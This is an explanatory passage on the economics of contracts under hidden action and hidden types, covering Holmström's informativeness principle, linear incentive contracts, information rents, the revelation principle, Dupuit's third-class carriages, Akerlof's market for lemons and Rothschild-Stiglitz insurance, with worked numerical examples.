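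A statistician would use the same ratio, f_a/f, to estimate the agent's effort from his output. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, calls this quite surprising, because the principal designed the contract and already knows which action it will lead the agent to take. She still has to reward and punish him as if she were judging his effort from the evidence, because otherwise he would not take that action.

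#### A repairman's contract

Holmström illustrates the condition with a repairman whose effort a determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The running time y has an exponential distribution, and each unit of it is worth 1 to the principal. The repairman's utility from pay is 2√w, and effort costs him a². For this distribution, f_a/f = (y − a)/a², so the condition becomes

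√w = λ + μ(y − a)/a²

If the repairman's outside option is 3/4, the best contract pays him w = (1/4 + y/2)², and he chooses a = 1/2. He gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts for the average time, and 9/16 if it lasts twice as long. The penalty for an early failure is smaller than the bonus for a long run, partly because early failures are common even when he has done his work properly.

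| | Effort visible | Effort hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Average pay | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Principal's average payoff | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The principal loses about 0.13. Of this, 0.06 is extra pay to compensate the agent for bearing risk, on top of the 0.25 she would have paid if she could have obtained the same effort of 1/2 for a fixed wage. She loses the other 0.07 because effort is lower than she would choose if she could see it.

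#### Two complications

It seems natural that better output should earn higher pay, but this need not hold. When the agent has only two possible actions, 1 − f_L/f_H takes the place of f_a/f, where L and H stand for low and high effort. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives an example with three outputs:

| | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
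| Chance with low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 − f_L/f_H | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |

The middle output is the clearest sign of low effort, so the agent earns less for it than for the low output. If he could destroy output without being caught, he would turn the middle output into the low one, so the principal would have to offer a contract in which pay never falls as output rises. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that higher output is always stronger evidence of effort.

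Another complication in the derivation is that the incentive equation ensures only that the agent cannot gain from a small change in effort. The agent might still prefer a large one. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975, Mirrlees (1999) showed that the method can therefore give the wrong answer. In 1985 William Rogerson proved that the method is valid if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort and effort has diminishing returns. Stole finds these conditions very strong and has trouble thinking of many distributions that meet them. The problem disappears when the agent has only a few possible actions, because the principal can then compare them directly.

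#### Why the principal must not relent

After the agent has acted but before the output appears, the risk in his pay no longer serves any purpose. Both parties would gain if the principal replaced his risky pay with a safe wage. But an agent who expected this would not work, so, as Stole points out, she has to commit not to renegotiate. Hermalin and Katz found, however, that renegotiation can make the parties better off if the principal has seen some sign of the agent's action that she could not prove in court, because her new offer can reflect what she saw.

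### What pay should depend on

A principal often has other evidence besides output, such as a supervisor's report or the results of similar workers. Call this additional signal s. The condition for the best contract stays the same, except that f now describes output and the signal together. Pay should therefore depend on s whenever f_a/f does. The ratio does not depend on s if we can write

f(y, s | a) = g(y | a) · h(s | y)

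When the agent's action affects a signal s only through output, someone who already knows the output learns nothing more about the action from s. A further signal therefore improves the contract exactly when it provides information about the action that output does not. This is the informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also discovered in 1979.

Holmström shows that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it is free. When pay depends only slightly on the signal, the gain in incentives is proportional to the size of that dependence, while the loss from the added risk is proportional to its square. A small enough dependence is therefore always worthwhile. However, the gain may be tiny, and this comparison leaves out the cost of collecting the information. The principal can save money by investigating only after a bad result, or at random.

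For example, suppose the repairman's machine can also fail because of a part he does not maintain. If one of his own parts fails first, the running time counts in his favour only if it is longer than average. If the other part fails first, the principal learns nothing about his work except that his parts had lasted at least that long, which always counts in his favour. He should therefore earn more for the same running time when the fault was not in his parts. By the same reasoning, a landlord should not penalise farm workers when a natural disaster destroys the crop.

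#### Insurance deductibles

Suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely by taking precautions, but these have no effect on how much a burglar steals. Let p(a) be the chance of a burglary and g(x) the distribution of the loss x if one occurs. For every size of loss, the density is p(a)g(x), so

f_a/f = p′(a)/p(a)

Once the insurer knows that a burglary took place, the amount stolen provides no further evidence about the householder's precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge the householder a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

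If precautions also affected the size of the loss, the deductible alone would no longer be best. Careful driving, for example, may make accidents less serious as well as less frequent, and a large loss would then be stronger evidence of carelessness. An insurer may also have to adjust the contract if customers can hide an accident, since nobody would report a loss smaller than the deductible. Kenneth Arrow had already justified deductibles without hidden action, but Holmström notes that Arrow's reasoning was different and depended partly on how insurers add their costs to the premium.

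#### Paying people relative to others

If two salespeople work in the same economy, comparing their sales helps show whether one of them was lazy or unlucky. The informativeness principle therefore supports relative performance pay, even though neither controls what the other sells. Holmström argues that each person's sales already depend on outside factors, and that comparison removes some of those factors' influence. He is responding to an apparent conflict with the view, common among accountants, that people should be responsible only for what they can control.

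Many contracts do not follow the principle. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives whose bonuses ignore the results of other firms in their industry. When the price of oil rises, the head of an oil company may receive a bonus because of luck. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried have argued that firms should exclude such windfalls from pay. Holmström agrees in many cases, but he would keep some link between oil executives' pay and the oil price, because they should consider the price when deciding how much to invest. Comparing colleagues can also discourage them from helping one another or encourage them to collude.

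### The price of risk

The general condition rarely gives a simple contract, so economists often use a special case that they can solve with a formula. Output is y = a + ε, where the noise ε has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the agent ca²/2, where c is now a constant. The principal pays him a fixed sum k plus a share β of output:

w(y) = k + βy

The agent's aversion to risk, r, does not depend on his wealth. The variance of his pay is β²σ², and bearing it is as bad for him as losing rβ²σ²/2 in cash. His payoff in money terms is therefore

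k + βa − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2

He chooses a = β/c, so a larger share makes him work harder. The fixed sum only divides the surplus, and the principal can set it so that he just accepts. She therefore chooses the share that maximises the total surplus:

β/c − β²/(2c) − rβ²σ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

The share is smaller when the agent is more risk-averse or output is a noisier measure of effort. It is also smaller when c is high, because the agent then responds less to incentives. With r = c = σ² = 1, the possible contracts compare as follows.

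| | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort, fixed wage | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden effort, β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden effort, β = 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| Hidden effort, β = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Hidden effort, β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best share is 1/2, and the surplus is half of what it would be if the principal could see the agent's effort. Of the 0.25 lost, half is the cost of risk and half comes from lower effort. Selling the firm to the agent (β = 1) would restore the first-best effort, but he would need so much compensation for the risk that no surplus would be left.

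The principal can also use the formula to value better information. Suppose a second agent does similar work and the correlation between the two agents' luck is 0.8. The principal can subtract 0.8 times the second agent's unexpected output from the first agent's, which cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. The best share rises to 0.74 and the surplus to 0.37, so the comparison recovers almost half of the loss.

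### Rare and extreme penalties

In this special case, the principal could do much better with a nonlinear contract. Mirrlees proved that she can come as close as she likes to the first-best by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty when output is extremely low. The result holds only if there is no limit to how badly off a penalty can make the agent.

Suppose σ² = 1, effort costs a²/2, and the principal wants a = 1. She penalises the agent if output falls more than z below its expected level. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. A little more effort reduces the chance of a penalty at the rate φ(z), so a penalty worth D units of utility motivates him if

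D · φ(z) = 1

The agent's expected loss from penalties is then D · Φ(−z) = Φ(−z)/φ(z). This is what she has to compensate him for.

| z | Chance of a penalty | Size of penalty D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 19 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 673,000 | 0.19 |

As the penalty becomes rarer and harsher, the expected loss falls slowly towards zero, because very low outputs are overwhelming evidence of low effort. With normal noise, f_a/f = (y − a)/σ², which falls without limit as output falls. The principal can therefore be almost certain that she will not punish an agent who has worked as he should. No contract is best, because she can always do better by making the penalty rarer and harsher.

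With other kinds of noise she can reach the first-best exactly. If the noise always lies between 0 and 1, an output below the agreed effort proves that the agent slacked. A large enough penalty for such outputs will deter him, and an agent who works as agreed never has to pay it.

Nobody recommends contracts like these. Holmström kept them out of his 1979 model by limiting pay, on the practical ground that the agent has only so much wealth. In his Nobel lecture he calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic but its assumptions too natural to dismiss, and he takes it as a sign that the model is missing something. The agent controls only his average output, while the principal can set a different payment for every possible output. She can therefore fine-tune the contract in ways that would fail if he had more freedom. For instance, a salesperson who can see halfway through the month that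 a target is safe or hopeless will stop trying. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that when the agent can adjust his effort as results come in, a linear contract can be the best one, which justifies the formula for β.

### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

The formula predicts that, other things being equal, pay will depend less on performance when performance is a noisier measure of effort. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the studies that had tested this prediction and found little support for it.

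| | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No significant relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the franchising studies, a franchisee has stronger incentives than a manager employed by the company because he keeps most of his outlet's profit. The companies franchised more where risk was higher. In 2022, Georgiadis still described the evidence for the trade-off between risk and incentives as "at best, weak".

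Prendergast argues that uncertainty also affects how much freedom the agent has. He describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks that he does it and pays him a salary. It knows much less about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide what to do and bases his pay on the project's profit, since it has no other good way to judge his decisions.

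In the simplest version of his model, the agent can work on either of two tasks. He knows what each will yield, but the principal knows only that both returns come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If she picks a task for him, she gets the average return. If she lets him choose and pays him for output, he picks the better one, which yields σ/√π more on average. Suppose measuring output costs her m more than monitoring effort, and the agent's personal preference between the tasks is negligible. Delegation and performance pay are then worthwhile if

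σ/√π > m, or σ > 1.77m

Greater uncertainty therefore leads to stronger incentives. The model assumes a risk-neutral agent, which removes the usual cost of risk. Prendergast accepts that this cost exists but denies that it must outweigh the benefit of delegation. He also expects his explanation to work best where output is easy to measure, as in farming and franchising. If the Armenian manager could easily falsify the accounts, performance pay might be less attractive there.

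Another defense of the original trade-off is that comparisons across jobs may mislead because people who tolerate risk well may choose risky jobs. In the formula, an agent with r = 1 and σ² = 1 should get a share of 0.5, but one with r = 0.1 and σ² = 4 should get 0.71. Incentives would then be stronger in the riskier job, even though risk weakens them for any given person. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found evidence of such sorting among farmers. After accounting for who matched with whom, they found that wealthier farmers, who can presumably bear more risk, were more likely to rent land outright than to share the crop, as the theory predicts.

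Managers may also choose how much risk their firms take. Szalay and Yokeeswaran (2014), in *Managerial Incentive Problems and Return Distributions*, study managers who choose both the average and the volatility of profits, and who differ in their aversion to risk and their cost of effort. If more risk-averse managers also tend to have higher costs of effort, and both traits are common knowledge, volatile profits and strong incentives occur together. Volatility is then partly the manager's choice, so it is not an independent measure of the risk he faces.

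Poor measurement of risk or incentives could also hide the trade-off, but Prendergast thinks this is less likely for executives and franchisees, whose contracts researchers can observe. The sorting argument is more persuasive because some direct evidence supports it. It also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any correlation between risk and incentives is possible when researchers cannot observe agents' tolerance for risk or their freedom to make decisions.

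## What does the principal lose when she cannot see the agent's type?

A principal who cannot see the agent's type has to pay some agents more than their costs, and she buys too little from others to limit the overpayment. This happens even when the agent is rich and risk-neutral, if he already knows his type when he signs.

In the earlier example, the producer's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4, V(q) = 10q − q²/2, and his outside option is zero. If the principal knew his cost, she would pay just enough to cover it, buying 8 units for 16 from a low-cost producer or 6 units for 24 from a high-cost one. She would keep the whole surplus of 32 or 18, respectively, for an average of 25.

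Now suppose the principal doesn't know the producer's cost and offers him both contracts. A high-cost producer takes the one meant for him, since he would lose 16 on the other. A low-cost producer makes no profit on the contract meant for him, but under the high-cost contract he can deliver 6 units at a cost of 12 and collect 24, so he poses as a high-cost producer. The principal therefore gets 6 units for 24 whatever the producer's cost is, which leaves her 18.

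She can get the low-cost producer to deliver 8 units by raising the payment for them from 16 to 28. He then earns 12 from either contract and, by the usual convention, chooses the one she prefers. Both quantities are now efficient, but she keeps only 19 on average. She can do better by making the high-cost contract less attractive to him.

### The best menu

Let L and H stand for low and high cost, ν for the probability of low cost, and Δ for the cost gap, θ_H − θ_L. Each producer's profit is U = t − θq. A low-cost producer who poses as a high-cost one gets the high-cost producer's profit and saves Δ on every unit, so the menu has to satisfy four constraints:

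Participation: U_L ≥ 0 and U_H ≥ 0

Incentive, low cost: U_L ≥ U_H + Δq_H

Incentive, high cost: U_H ≥ U_L − Δq_L

Adding the two incentive constraints gives q_L ≥ q_H, so no menu can get the high-cost producer to deliver more than the low-cost one.

Laffont and Martimort solve the problem by guessing which constraints matter and checking the others afterwards. If the high-cost producer breaks even, the low-cost producer must do at least as well, since he can deliver the same quantity more cheaply. His participation constraint is therefore redundant. The high-cost producer has little reason to pose as a low-cost one, so we can set his incentive constraint aside for now. That leaves his participation constraint and the low-cost producer's incentive constraint. The principal lowers both profits until these two hold exactly:

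U_H = 0 and U_L = Δq_H

The low-cost producer's profit is his information rent. It equals the cost gap multiplied by the high-cost producer's output, because that is what he would save by posing as a high-cost producer. His own output does not affect it.

The principal's average payoff is the surplus minus this rent:

ν[V(q_L) − θ_L q_L − Δq_H] + (1 − ν)[V(q_H) − θ_H q_H]

She has no reason to distort q_L, which affects only the surplus. A larger q_H also raises the rent, so she stops buying from the high-cost producer before the value of another unit falls to his cost:

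V′(q_L) = θ_L

V′(q_H) = θ_H + Δν/(1 − ν)

In the example, the first condition is 10 − q_L = 2, so q_L = 8. The second is 10 − q_H = 4 + 2, so q_H = 4. The principal pays 16 for 4 units and 24 for 8 units, and the low-cost producer earns a rent of 8. A high-cost producer would lose 8 by delivering 8 units for 24, so the constraint we set aside also holds.

The first cuts in q_H lose little surplus. Buying 5 units instead of 6 from a high-cost producer lowers the surplus from 18 to 17.5 and the low-cost producer's rent by 2. If the two types are equally likely, the principal loses 0.25 in expected surplus and saves 1 in expected rent. Cutting from 5 to 4 loses another 0.75 and again saves 1. Cutting from 4 to 3 would lose 1.25 and save only 1, so she stops at 4.

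| | Low-cost producer | High-cost producer | Low-cost producer's rent | Average surplus | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cost | 8 units for 16 | 6 units for 24 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Hidden cost, same contracts | 6 units for 24 | 6 units for 24 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Hidden cost, efficient quantities | 8 units for 28 | 6 units for 24 | 12 | 25 | 19 |
| Hidden cost, best menu | 8 units for 24 | 4 units for 16 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
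| Hidden cost, low-cost producers only | 8 units for 16 | No trade | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Even with the best menu of contracts, the principal earns 5 less on average than she would if she knew the producer's cost. The producer receives 4 of this as rent, and the other 1 is surplus that nobody receives. She would pay up to 5 to learn the producer's cost before making an offer.

### When she turns high-cost producers away

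The principal can avoid paying any rent by offering only 8 units for 16, which a high-cost producer will refuse. This is her worst option at equal odds, but it improves as low-cost producers become more common. The quantity she buys from a high-cost producer is

q_H = 6 − 2ν/(1 − ν)

which reaches zero at ν = 3/4.

| Probability of low cost | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
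| Units from a high-cost producer | 5.33 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-cost producer's rent | 10.67 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Principal's average payoff | 18.67 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28.8 |
| Her payoff if she knew the cost | 21.5 | 25 | 27.33 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

When the probability is 3/4, the producer earns no rent, but the principal still gets 4.5 less than she could if she knew the cost. All of this is lost surplus, because one time in four she gives up a trade that could have created 18.

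The principal always gains when low costs become more likely, but the producer may not. In the example, as the chance of low cost increases, his average rent, calculated before he knows his type, rises to 4 at equal odds and then falls. Laffont and Martimort point out that a higher chance of low cost makes the producer more likely to earn a rent but also leads the principal to cut it.

Whether the principal excludes high-cost producers depends on how much she values the first units. If the value of another unit rose without limit as the quantity approached zero, she would always buy at least a little from a high-cost producer, unless the producer had a good alternative. In the example with equal odds, if both types could earn more than 8 but less than 18 elsewhere, she would turn high-cost producers away even though trading with them would be worthwhile.

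### Could a cleverer procedure do better?

According to the revelation principle, the principal needs to offer only one contract for each type, so two are enough here. She could also question the producer, negotiate over several rounds or offer a longer price list, but any result she can achieve in these ways is also available from the two-contract menu.

The proof is short. Suppose the producer can choose any message m, which may be a whole series of answers, and the rules then set a quantity q(m) and a payment t(m). Let m*(θ) be the best message for a producer with cost θ. For every other message m,

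t(m*(θ)) − θq(m*(θ)) ≥ t(m) − θq(m)

Suppose the principal instead asks the agent for his cost and promises to apply the old rules as if he had sent the best message for the cost he reports. If his true cost is θ and he reports θ′, he gets the result of sending m*(θ′). He could have sent that message under the old rules, and by the inequality he would not have gained from it. He therefore reports θ, and every type gets the same quantity and payment as before.

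So in the example, no procedure can give the principal more than 20 on average. She still has to pay the rent that makes honesty worthwhile for the producer, but she doesn't have to ask him his cost, because he reveals it by choosing a contract. Allan Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973 while studying voting, and Roger Myerson extended it in 1979 to agents who are uncertain about one another's types.

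The promise in the proof is essential. Once a producer has chosen the contract for 4 units, the principal knows that his cost is 4 per unit. She would then want to buy 2 more units, which are worth 10 to her and cost him 8. But a low-cost producer who expected this would choose the small contract and wait for the second offer. He would be paid 24 in total for 6 units, for a profit of 12 instead of 8. The principal therefore has to commit to buying only 4 units from a high-cost producer, even though she will later know that 2 more would be worth more to her than they cost.

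### More than two types

With more types, the rents accumulate. Suppose the cost per unit is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4:

| Cost per unit | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient quantity | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Quantity in the best menu | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Payment | 26 | 22 | 16 |
| Rent | 10 | 4 | 0 |

A producer with a cost of 3 per unit could deliver 4 units for 16 and keep 4, so his own contract must leave him at least 4. A producer with a cost of 2 per unit could take that contract, deliver its 6 units, and earn the same 4 plus the 6 he saves on costs, so his rent is 10.

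He would earn only 8 by posing as the producer with the highest cost. The principal can therefore concentrate on keeping each type from claiming the next higher cost, which greatly simplifies the problem when there are many types. This relies on single crossing, or the Spence-Mirrlees condition, which requires that a producer with a lower cost type also have a lower cost for each additional unit. If we draw curves through the combinations of quantity and payment that leave each type equally well off, a curve for one type then crosses a curve for another at most once.

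The principal may still have to treat different types alike. Suppose the probabilities of costs 2, 3 and 4 are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. Producers with a cost of 3 are rare, and those with a cost of 2 are tempted to imitate them, so the principal would like to buy only 2.5 units from producers with a cost of 3 and about 4.8 from those with a cost of 4. No menu can achieve this, since the quantity cannot rise with the cost. Her best choice is to buy about 4.4 units from both of these types, an outcome called bunching.

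#### Virtual costs

Most of the literature lets the type take any value in a range. Let F(θ) be the probability that the cost is at most θ, and f(θ) the corresponding density. A producer whose cost is slightly below θ can imitate one with cost θ and save the difference on every unit. The rent must therefore fall at the rate q(θ) as the cost rises, from the lowest cost to the highest, θ_max, where it is zero:

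U(θ) = ∫ q(τ) dτ, for τ from θ to θ_max

An extra unit from producers with cost θ raises the rent of everyone with a lower cost, and the share of such producers is F(θ). The average rent is therefore ∫ q(θ)F(θ) dθ, and the principal's average payoff is

∫ [V(q(θ)) − (θ + F(θ)/f(θ)) q(θ)] f(θ) dθ

She behaves as if each producer's cost were θ + F(θ)/f(θ), which economists call his virtual cost. The second term is what she pays in rents to other types when she buys another unit from him. She can now choose each quantity separately:

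V′(q(θ)) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

If all costs between 2 and 4 are equally likely, F/f is θ − 2 and the virtual cost is 2θ − 2. The principal buys 12 − 2θ units, while the efficient quantity is 10 − θ. The two quantities are equal at a cost of 2, because there are no cheaper producers whose rents could rise. At every higher cost, she buys too little. She keeps 18.67 on average, compared with 24.67 if she could see the cost.

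The principal can offer one payment schedule instead of a separate contract for every possible cost. She pays 6q − q²/4 − 4 for any quantity q between 4 and 8 and lets the producer choose. He increases the quantity until the marginal payment, 6 − q/2 per unit, falls to his unit cost θ, so he delivers exactly 12 − 2θ.

This method works if the virtual cost rises with the true cost, as it does for most familiar distributions. Otherwise the formula may give quantities that rise with cost, and the principal has to offer the same contract to a whole range of types. Carroll, who studies the equivalent problem for a seller, notes that the seller may then gain by randomising, for example by offering some customers a chance of better quality instead of a guaranteed level.

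### Third-class carriages

When the principal is a seller, the customer's type is how much he values the product. Suppose he gets θq from quality q. The seller then behaves as if he valued it at his virtual value:

[θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] q

The seller now worries that customers who value quality highly will choose the version meant for those who value it less. She therefore gives the customers who value quality most the efficient level, and gives everyone else less than is efficient. Economists call this "no distortion at the top".

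Jules Dupuit, a French civil engineer, described the idea in the 1840s. At the time, some railways carried third-class passengers in open carriages with wooden benches. Dupuit argued that the companies did this to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling in third, not to save the small cost of a roof and upholstery. As Carroll quotes him, a company treated the poor this way "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich". He thought a company would refuse to improve the carriages even if the state paid for it. Ekelund (2000), in *The Economist Dupuit on Theory, Institutions, and Policy*, credits him with discovering the theories of price discrimination and of deliberately distorted quality.

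Dupuit also gave a numerical example of the temptation to switch. Suppose 20 passengers would pay at least 7 for a journey, another 21 would pay between 4 and 7, and each costs the railway 2 to carry. Fares of 7 and 4 would bring in 142 after these costs if everyone travelled in the intended class. Dupuit supposed that 4 of the 20 would choose the cheaper class, which would reduce the total to 130. If the railway lowered the cheaper fare to 3, he supposed that 6 of them would switch, and the railway would make only 106 despite carrying 9 more passengers.

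The producer example also applies to a railway. Suppose comfort q costs the company q²/2 per passenger, and half the passengers value each unit of comfort at 8 and the other half at 6. The surplus from each passenger is the same as from a producer whose cost was 2 or 4. The company's best choice is to offer a second class with comfort 8 at a fare of 56, and a third class with comfort 4 at a fare of 24. Third-class comfort of 6 would be efficient, and third-class passengers would pay 36 for it. But second-class passengers would then have a surplus of 12 if they switched to third class, so the company would have to cut their fare to 52 to keep them, and its average profit per passenger would fall from 20 to 19.

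Some contemporaries found the practice cruel. An article from the *Railway Times*, reproduced by The Victorian Web, objected to making twenty third-class passengers suffer in the hope of driving two of them into a more expensive carriage. The company also has less to gain with those proportions. The distortion depends on the ratio of passengers who might pay more to those who won't, which here is 2 to 18. In the example, the company's best level of third-class comfort would be about 5.8, close to the efficient level of 6.

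Dupuit also claimed that companies made first class excessively luxurious for the same reason. Carroll objects that the model does not predict this. The company has to stop the rich from buying the cheap ticket, and extra luxury in first class is a wasteful way to do it. But he adds that his objection depends on assuming that every passenger has the same outside option.

Suppose instead that the rich, who value each unit of comfort at 8, could get a net benefit of 18 by travelling in a private coach. To attract them, the company could offer comfort 8 for only 46, but the other passengers would want it too, since they value it at 48. The company does better to offer comfort 9 for 54, which is just as good for the rich and doesn't attract the others. Dupuit described this kind of excess, although its purpose here is to keep poorer passengers out. Laffont and Martimort call such cases countervailing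 incentives. However, third class would no longer tempt the rich, so the company could give it the efficient comfort of 6. With only two classes, the model can therefore explain either hard benches or excessive luxury, but not both at once.

### Quality, loans and taxes

In 1978, Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out the modern theory of a seller who offers several qualities. The same calculation applies to a lender who doesn't know how productive each borrowing firm is. She lends the efficient amount to the most productive firms and too little to the others, so that productive firms won't pretend to be unproductive to repay less.

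Income tax raises a similar problem. A government can observe what people earn but not their ability or how hard they work. If it taxes high incomes heavily to help people with low ability, an able person can work less, earn the same as they do and pay the same tax. William Vickrey set out the problem in 1945 and derived an equation for the best tax, but he could not solve it. James Mirrlees solved it in 1971. Taxpayers cannot refuse the contract, so the government has to balance its budget instead of meeting a participation constraint. It limits rents in order to redistribute income rather than to make a profit.

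### Regulating a monopoly

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied the theory to a regulator who sets a firm's price and subsidy according to the cost it reports. The regulator cares about both consumers and the firm, but gives the firm's profit a weight α of less than one. A rent is then only a partial loss to her, and the condition for the high-cost firm becomes

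V′(q_H) = θ_H + (1 − α)Δν/(1 − ν)

In this case V′(q_H) is also the price consumers pay. With the numbers from the producer example, a regulator who ignores profit sets a price of 6 for a firm whose cost is 4, and consumers buy 4 units. If she gives profit half the weight of consumers' gains, the price is 5 and they buy 5 units. If she weights the two equally, the price equals the firm's cost.

A regulator who does not mind who gets the surplus could give all of it to the firm, much as in the earlier sale to the agent. As Baron and Myerson observe, the firm would then set its price equal to its marginal cost. But consumers would be no better off than if the firm did not exist, and charging more than 18 for the right to the surplus would drive out a high-cost firm. Even a regulator who gives profit full weight may want to limit rents if she has to fund subsidies with taxes that do harm elsewhere.

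Many regulators cannot pay subsidies or charge firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which the best policy is then a price cap. This resembles the cap on a biased agent's decisions in the delegation model, but here the firm must also be willing to operate. Under some conditions the regulator sets the cap high enough for every firm to operate, while under others she may do better to exclude those with the highest costs.

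#### Why she cannot simply remove the distortion

Suppose a private buyer uses the menu that is best for her, and a regulator with no more information than she has orders her to buy the efficient 6 units from high-cost producers. She must now pay low-cost producers 28 for their 8 units, or they will pose as high-cost. Average surplus rises from 24 to 25, but the buyer's payoff falls from 20 to 19. The producer's average profit rises from 4 to 6, and all of that gain goes to low-cost producers.

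The regulator cannot use part of that gain to compensate the buyer. If she taxes producers who deliver 8 units, they will deliver 6 instead. If she taxes every producer, those with high costs will refuse to trade because they only break even. To collect the money, she would have to know which producers have low costs, which she can't see.

Laffont and Martimort conclude that the distortion does not justify intervention on efficiency grounds, and that any case for intervention has to rest on redistribution. This is right if an improvement must leave nobody worse off. But the order raises total surplus, so a regulator who weighs producers and buyers equally would still issue it.

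## How can hidden types shrink or destroy a market?

A producer's hidden cost affected what the principal had to pay him, but each unit was worth the same to her no matter who made it. In other markets, the agent's type also affects what she gets from the deal. A used car may be faulty, and a person buying health insurance may be ill. The terms she offers then affect who accepts, and therefore what the deal is worth to her. This is adverse selection in its original sense, and it can prevent trades that would benefit both sides.

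### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970) illustrated the problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*, whose title uses an American name for bad cars. In his example, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would create value. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars sell at the same price p.

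An owner will sell only if the price is at least as high as the car's value to him. At any price up to 2, the cars on offer therefore have qualities between 0 and p:

Average quality on offer: p/2

Average value to a buyer: 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

At any price, buyers would pay more than the cars on offer were worth to them on average. Even at prices above 2, when every owner would sell, the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no cars are sold, and buyers and sellers together miss out on an average gain of 0.5 per car.

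Suppose buyers first offer 1.5, the average car's value to them. The owners of the best quarter of the cars refuse, and the remaining cars are worth 1.125 to buyers on average. If buyers lower their offer to 1.125, more owners withdraw. The price falls by another quarter each round.

Buyers' ignorance of quality would not shrink the market if sellers were equally ignorant. If owners knew only that the average quality was 1, they would accept any price above 1, and buyers would pay up to 1.5. Akerlof finds that all the cars can then be sold, as they can when both sides know each car's quality.

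The market need not disappear completely. Suppose an inspector keeps cars with a quality below 0.5 off the market. Buyers now break even when

p = 1.5 × (0.5 + p)/2, which gives p = 1.5

Owners of cars with qualities between 0.5 and 1.5 sell, while owners of better cars still do not. Excluding the worst quarter of the cars therefore revives trade in half of all the cars. The owners of the excluded cars lose nothing, since they could not sell before either.

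Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 found it hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 per cent of those over 65 did. An insurer could not simply raise the premium to match the risk, because healthier applicants would drop out. He also applied this reasoning to credit in India, where village moneylenders charged 15 to 50 per cent while large city banks lent at 6 to 10 per cent. A middleman who borrowed from a bank to undercut the moneylender would tend to attract the borrowers whom the moneylender knew to avoid.

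The inefficiency comes from a gap between average and marginal cost. Einav and Finkelstein (2011) explain in *Selection in Insurance Markets* that an insurer's premium has to cover the average cost of everyone who buys. But whether it is worth insuring one more person depends on that person's own cost, which is lower than the average if the sickest people buy first. Some people therefore go without insurance they value at more than it would cost to provide. The number varies by market, and everyone may still buy if people differ little in risk or are very risk-averse.

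### Insurers who compete on cover

Buyers in Akerlof's model could vary only the price, but an insurer can also limit the amount of cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how this allows customers to sort themselves. In their model, the insurers are the principals and are risk-neutral. New insurers can enter the market freely, and each customer can buy only one policy. In equilibrium, no policy loses money, and nobody could offer another policy without making a loss.

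Suppose each customer has wealth of 100, may lose 64 of it, and has a utility equal to the square root of his wealth. The chance of a loss is 0.25 for low-risk customers and 0.5 for high-risk ones. Without insurance, a low-risk customer's average utility is

0.75 × √100 + 0.25 × √36 = 9

This is as good for him as having 81 for certain. A high-risk customer's average utility is 8, which is as good as 64.

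If insurers could see each customer's risk, they would sell full cover at cost, charging low-risk customers 16 and high-risk customers 32. Low-risk customers would be left with 84 and high-risk customers with 68. When insurers cannot see the risk, everyone buys the policy priced at 16, and the insurer loses 16 on each high-risk customer.

Insurers can still sell high-risk customers full cover for 32, but they have to make the low-risk policy unattractive to them. Let x be the amount that policy pays after a loss. At the low-risk price of x/4, a high-risk customer is indifferent between the two policies when

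½√(100 − x/4) + ½√(36 + 3x/4) = √68

The solution is x ≈ 10.5, so low-risk customers can insure only about a sixth of their possible loss, for a premium of 2.6.

| | Low-risk customer | High-risk customer |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 81 | 64 |
| Visible risks, full cover at cost | 84 | 68 |
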